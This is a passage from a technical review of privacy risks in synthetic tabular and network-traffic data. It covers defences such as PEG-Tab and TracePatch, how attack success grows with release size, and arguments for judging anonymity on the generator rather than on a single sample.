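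Li and colleagues chose the value of λ for each generator on one dataset and kept it for the other four. The number of near copies never increased on those four. PEG-Tab's output was more useful than the filter's in 12 of the 16 combinations of dataset and generator. It had fewer near copies than the filter's in four combinations, the same number in eight and more in four. The filter was usually the better choice for TabDDPM, which produced hardly any near copies to begin with.

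Unlike the tests of TLP, the tests of PEG-Tab included a shadow-model membership attack that was not used to design the method. With PEG-Tab, this attack's AUC rose by 0.003 and that of DOMIAS fell by 0.003. Both changes are small enough to be chance. PEG-Tab reduces copying, but there is no sign that it makes membership inference harder.

PEG-Tab also compares every row with the training table, so repeated releases might leave gaps around real records, as a filter can. Li and colleagues didn't test repeated releases. Adding PEG-Tab to a differentially private generator would cancel the guarantee unless the developer made the comparisons differentially private too.

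### Disguising synthetic traffic

For network traffic, Jin and colleagues offer TracePatch as a defence against TraceBleed, their own attack on sources. It changes packet sizes and the times between packets in a finished synthetic trace:

1. Train a copy of TraceBleed on the real traffic.
2. Use it to find the time windows in the synthetic trace that are too similar to a real source.
3. Search for small changes that would move each of those windows away from the source.
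4. Pass the changes to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of rules. It keeps as much of each change as it can without distorting the overall traffic.
5. Repeat for several rounds.

Suppose a flow has four gaps of 20 milliseconds between packets, and the search in step 3 proposes extending one of them to 50. The flow would then last 110 milliseconds instead of 80. The solver could keep the long gap and shorten the other three to 10 milliseconds each, so the total stays at 80. TracePatch also slows some sources and speeds up others, so that the changes partly cancel out across the trace.

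On NetShare's version of the CAIDA trace, TracePatch lowered TraceBleed's F1 score below that of guessing but reduced fidelity by 9% (5% according to the paper's introduction). By comparison, NetShare with source-level differential privacy could generate only single-packet flows. Processing a million packets took about 52 minutes per round.

TracePatch also had little effect on anomaly detectors trained on output from RealTabFormer, which can generate both packets and tables. This is only a modest achievement because the detector's results in one of the five set-ups were already 450% off without TracePatch.

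TracePatch is another defence tested with the same attack used to build it. Jin and colleagues say it protects against a range of attackers, but they report results only for that attack, TraceBleed. A real attacker would train on different reference traffic and get a different model, and the same changes might not work against it. TraceBleed also uses only packet sizes and timing, so changes that defeat it may leave patterns in other fields, such as ports. Even when an attack's F1 score is below that of guessing, its accusations can still be accurate, as they were for some of the private traffic generators.

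### How much to release

Without a formal guarantee, larger releases are more likely to contain a copy of a training row. Suppose a generator reproduces row 5 on average once every 20,000 rows. A release of 10,000 rows has a 39% chance of containing the copy, and a release of 100,000 rows has a 99% chance.

LevAtt's results follow this pattern. Ward and colleagues used RealTabFormer to generate between 0.25 and 10 times as many rows as the training set, and the attack's AUC rose with each increase. On a table of faults in steel plates, the AUC rose by about 0.2 as the synthetic data grew from one to ten times the size of the training set.

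TraceBleed's F1 score rose by an average of 59% over the same range, and by 83% for the generators with differential privacy. Some of this increase may come from flagging more sources rather than flagging them more accurately. TraceBleed looks for the synthetic window nearest to the target's traffic, and a larger trace contains more windows that might be close to any source's traffic. In the CAIDA test, 26 of the 45 sources were in the training data. Random guessing would have an F1 score of 0.54, and flagging all 45 sources would raise it to 0.73. LevAtt's AUC doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on how members rank against non-members.

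Tran and colleagues found no rise in the extraction rate when they doubled the amount of synthetic traffic. This is compatible with the other results because the rate is a share of the output. If 40 of 100 synthetic captures contain training content and the output doubles to 200 captures, 80 of them containing training content, the rate is still 40%, but an attacker has twice as many of those captures to read.

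Defences also weaken as the model generates more data. With the same settings, TracePatch reduced TraceBleed's F1 score by 12% when the synthetic trace was as large as the original, but by only 0.6% when it was ten times as large. A defence that works in a test on 10,000 rows may therefore not work for 100,000.

These results are consistent with the post-processing rule, under which a differentially private generator can produce any amount of data without weakening its guarantee. The guarantee limits how much an attacker can learn, but a small release may reveal much less than the limit allows. At ε = 1, for example, no attack can identify more than 2.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate. An attack might identify 1.3% from a small release and 2.4% from a very large one, both within the limit. The limit hardly matters for TraceBleed, because the guarantees cover single packets or flows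 and the attack targets whole sources.

### Judging the model or the sample

Sharing the generator is the extreme case of a large release, because users can draw as many rows as they like. They can also request rows describing particular kinds of people and, if they have the weights, examine those. Jin and colleagues warn against treating a shared generator as a safe substitute for a synthetic trace.

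Some evidence suggests that users can probe a shared table model for its training records. *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning* tested a model that predicts missing values instead of generating rows. The user supplies a set of example rows along with the row to complete. In the attack, the examples were copies of the target row, one for each possible answer, so they gave no hint of the right one. If the fine-tuned model still favoured the true answer more than the original model did, it had probably seen the row. The attack detected memorisation in eight of ten tasks, with an AUC of up to 0.67. Most of the effect disappeared under realistic training, in which the model learned several tasks at once from randomly chosen rows.

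Ganev and De Cristofaro argue in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* that regulators and publishers should judge anonymity on the model rather than on one sample from it. Companies used to discard a generator after producing one table, but many now sell continuing access to it, so a test on one file doesn't cover the others that users could create. Similarity tests can pass one sample and fail the next, even when the model and the real data are the same. If a generator copies one real row once in every 20,000 rows on average, a check on 1,000 rows will miss the copy 95% of the time, but a customer who generates a million rows will receive it about 50 times.

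Under European guidance, anonymity depends on whether someone could single out a person, link records about them or infer something about them. The paper matches each risk to a type of attack on the model. For singling out, the attacker checks whether the model's behaviour, or a privacy score, changes when a person's record is added. The paper uses membership inference to represent linking and attribute inference to represent inference. On this basis, it concludes that differential privacy can make a model anonymous if the developer applies it properly, and that similarity tests can't. It also cites a European Data Protection Board opinion that assessments of AI models should consider direct access to the model. It sets no threshold for how successful an attack must be before a model stops being anonymous, and there is no agreed epsilon either.

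The argument is strongest for companies that sell access to a generator. European law considers only the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and Plasencia Palacios and colleagues say that attackers rarely have access to the generator in practice. If a hospital publishes one file and deletes the generator, nobody can draw a second sample, so the relevant test is attacks on the file. Judging the model is still more cautious, because a file drawn from it can't reveal more about the patients than the model does, provided the hospital publishes the file as it was drawn. If the hospital uses the real records to decide which rows to delete or repair, the file can contain information that the model never did.
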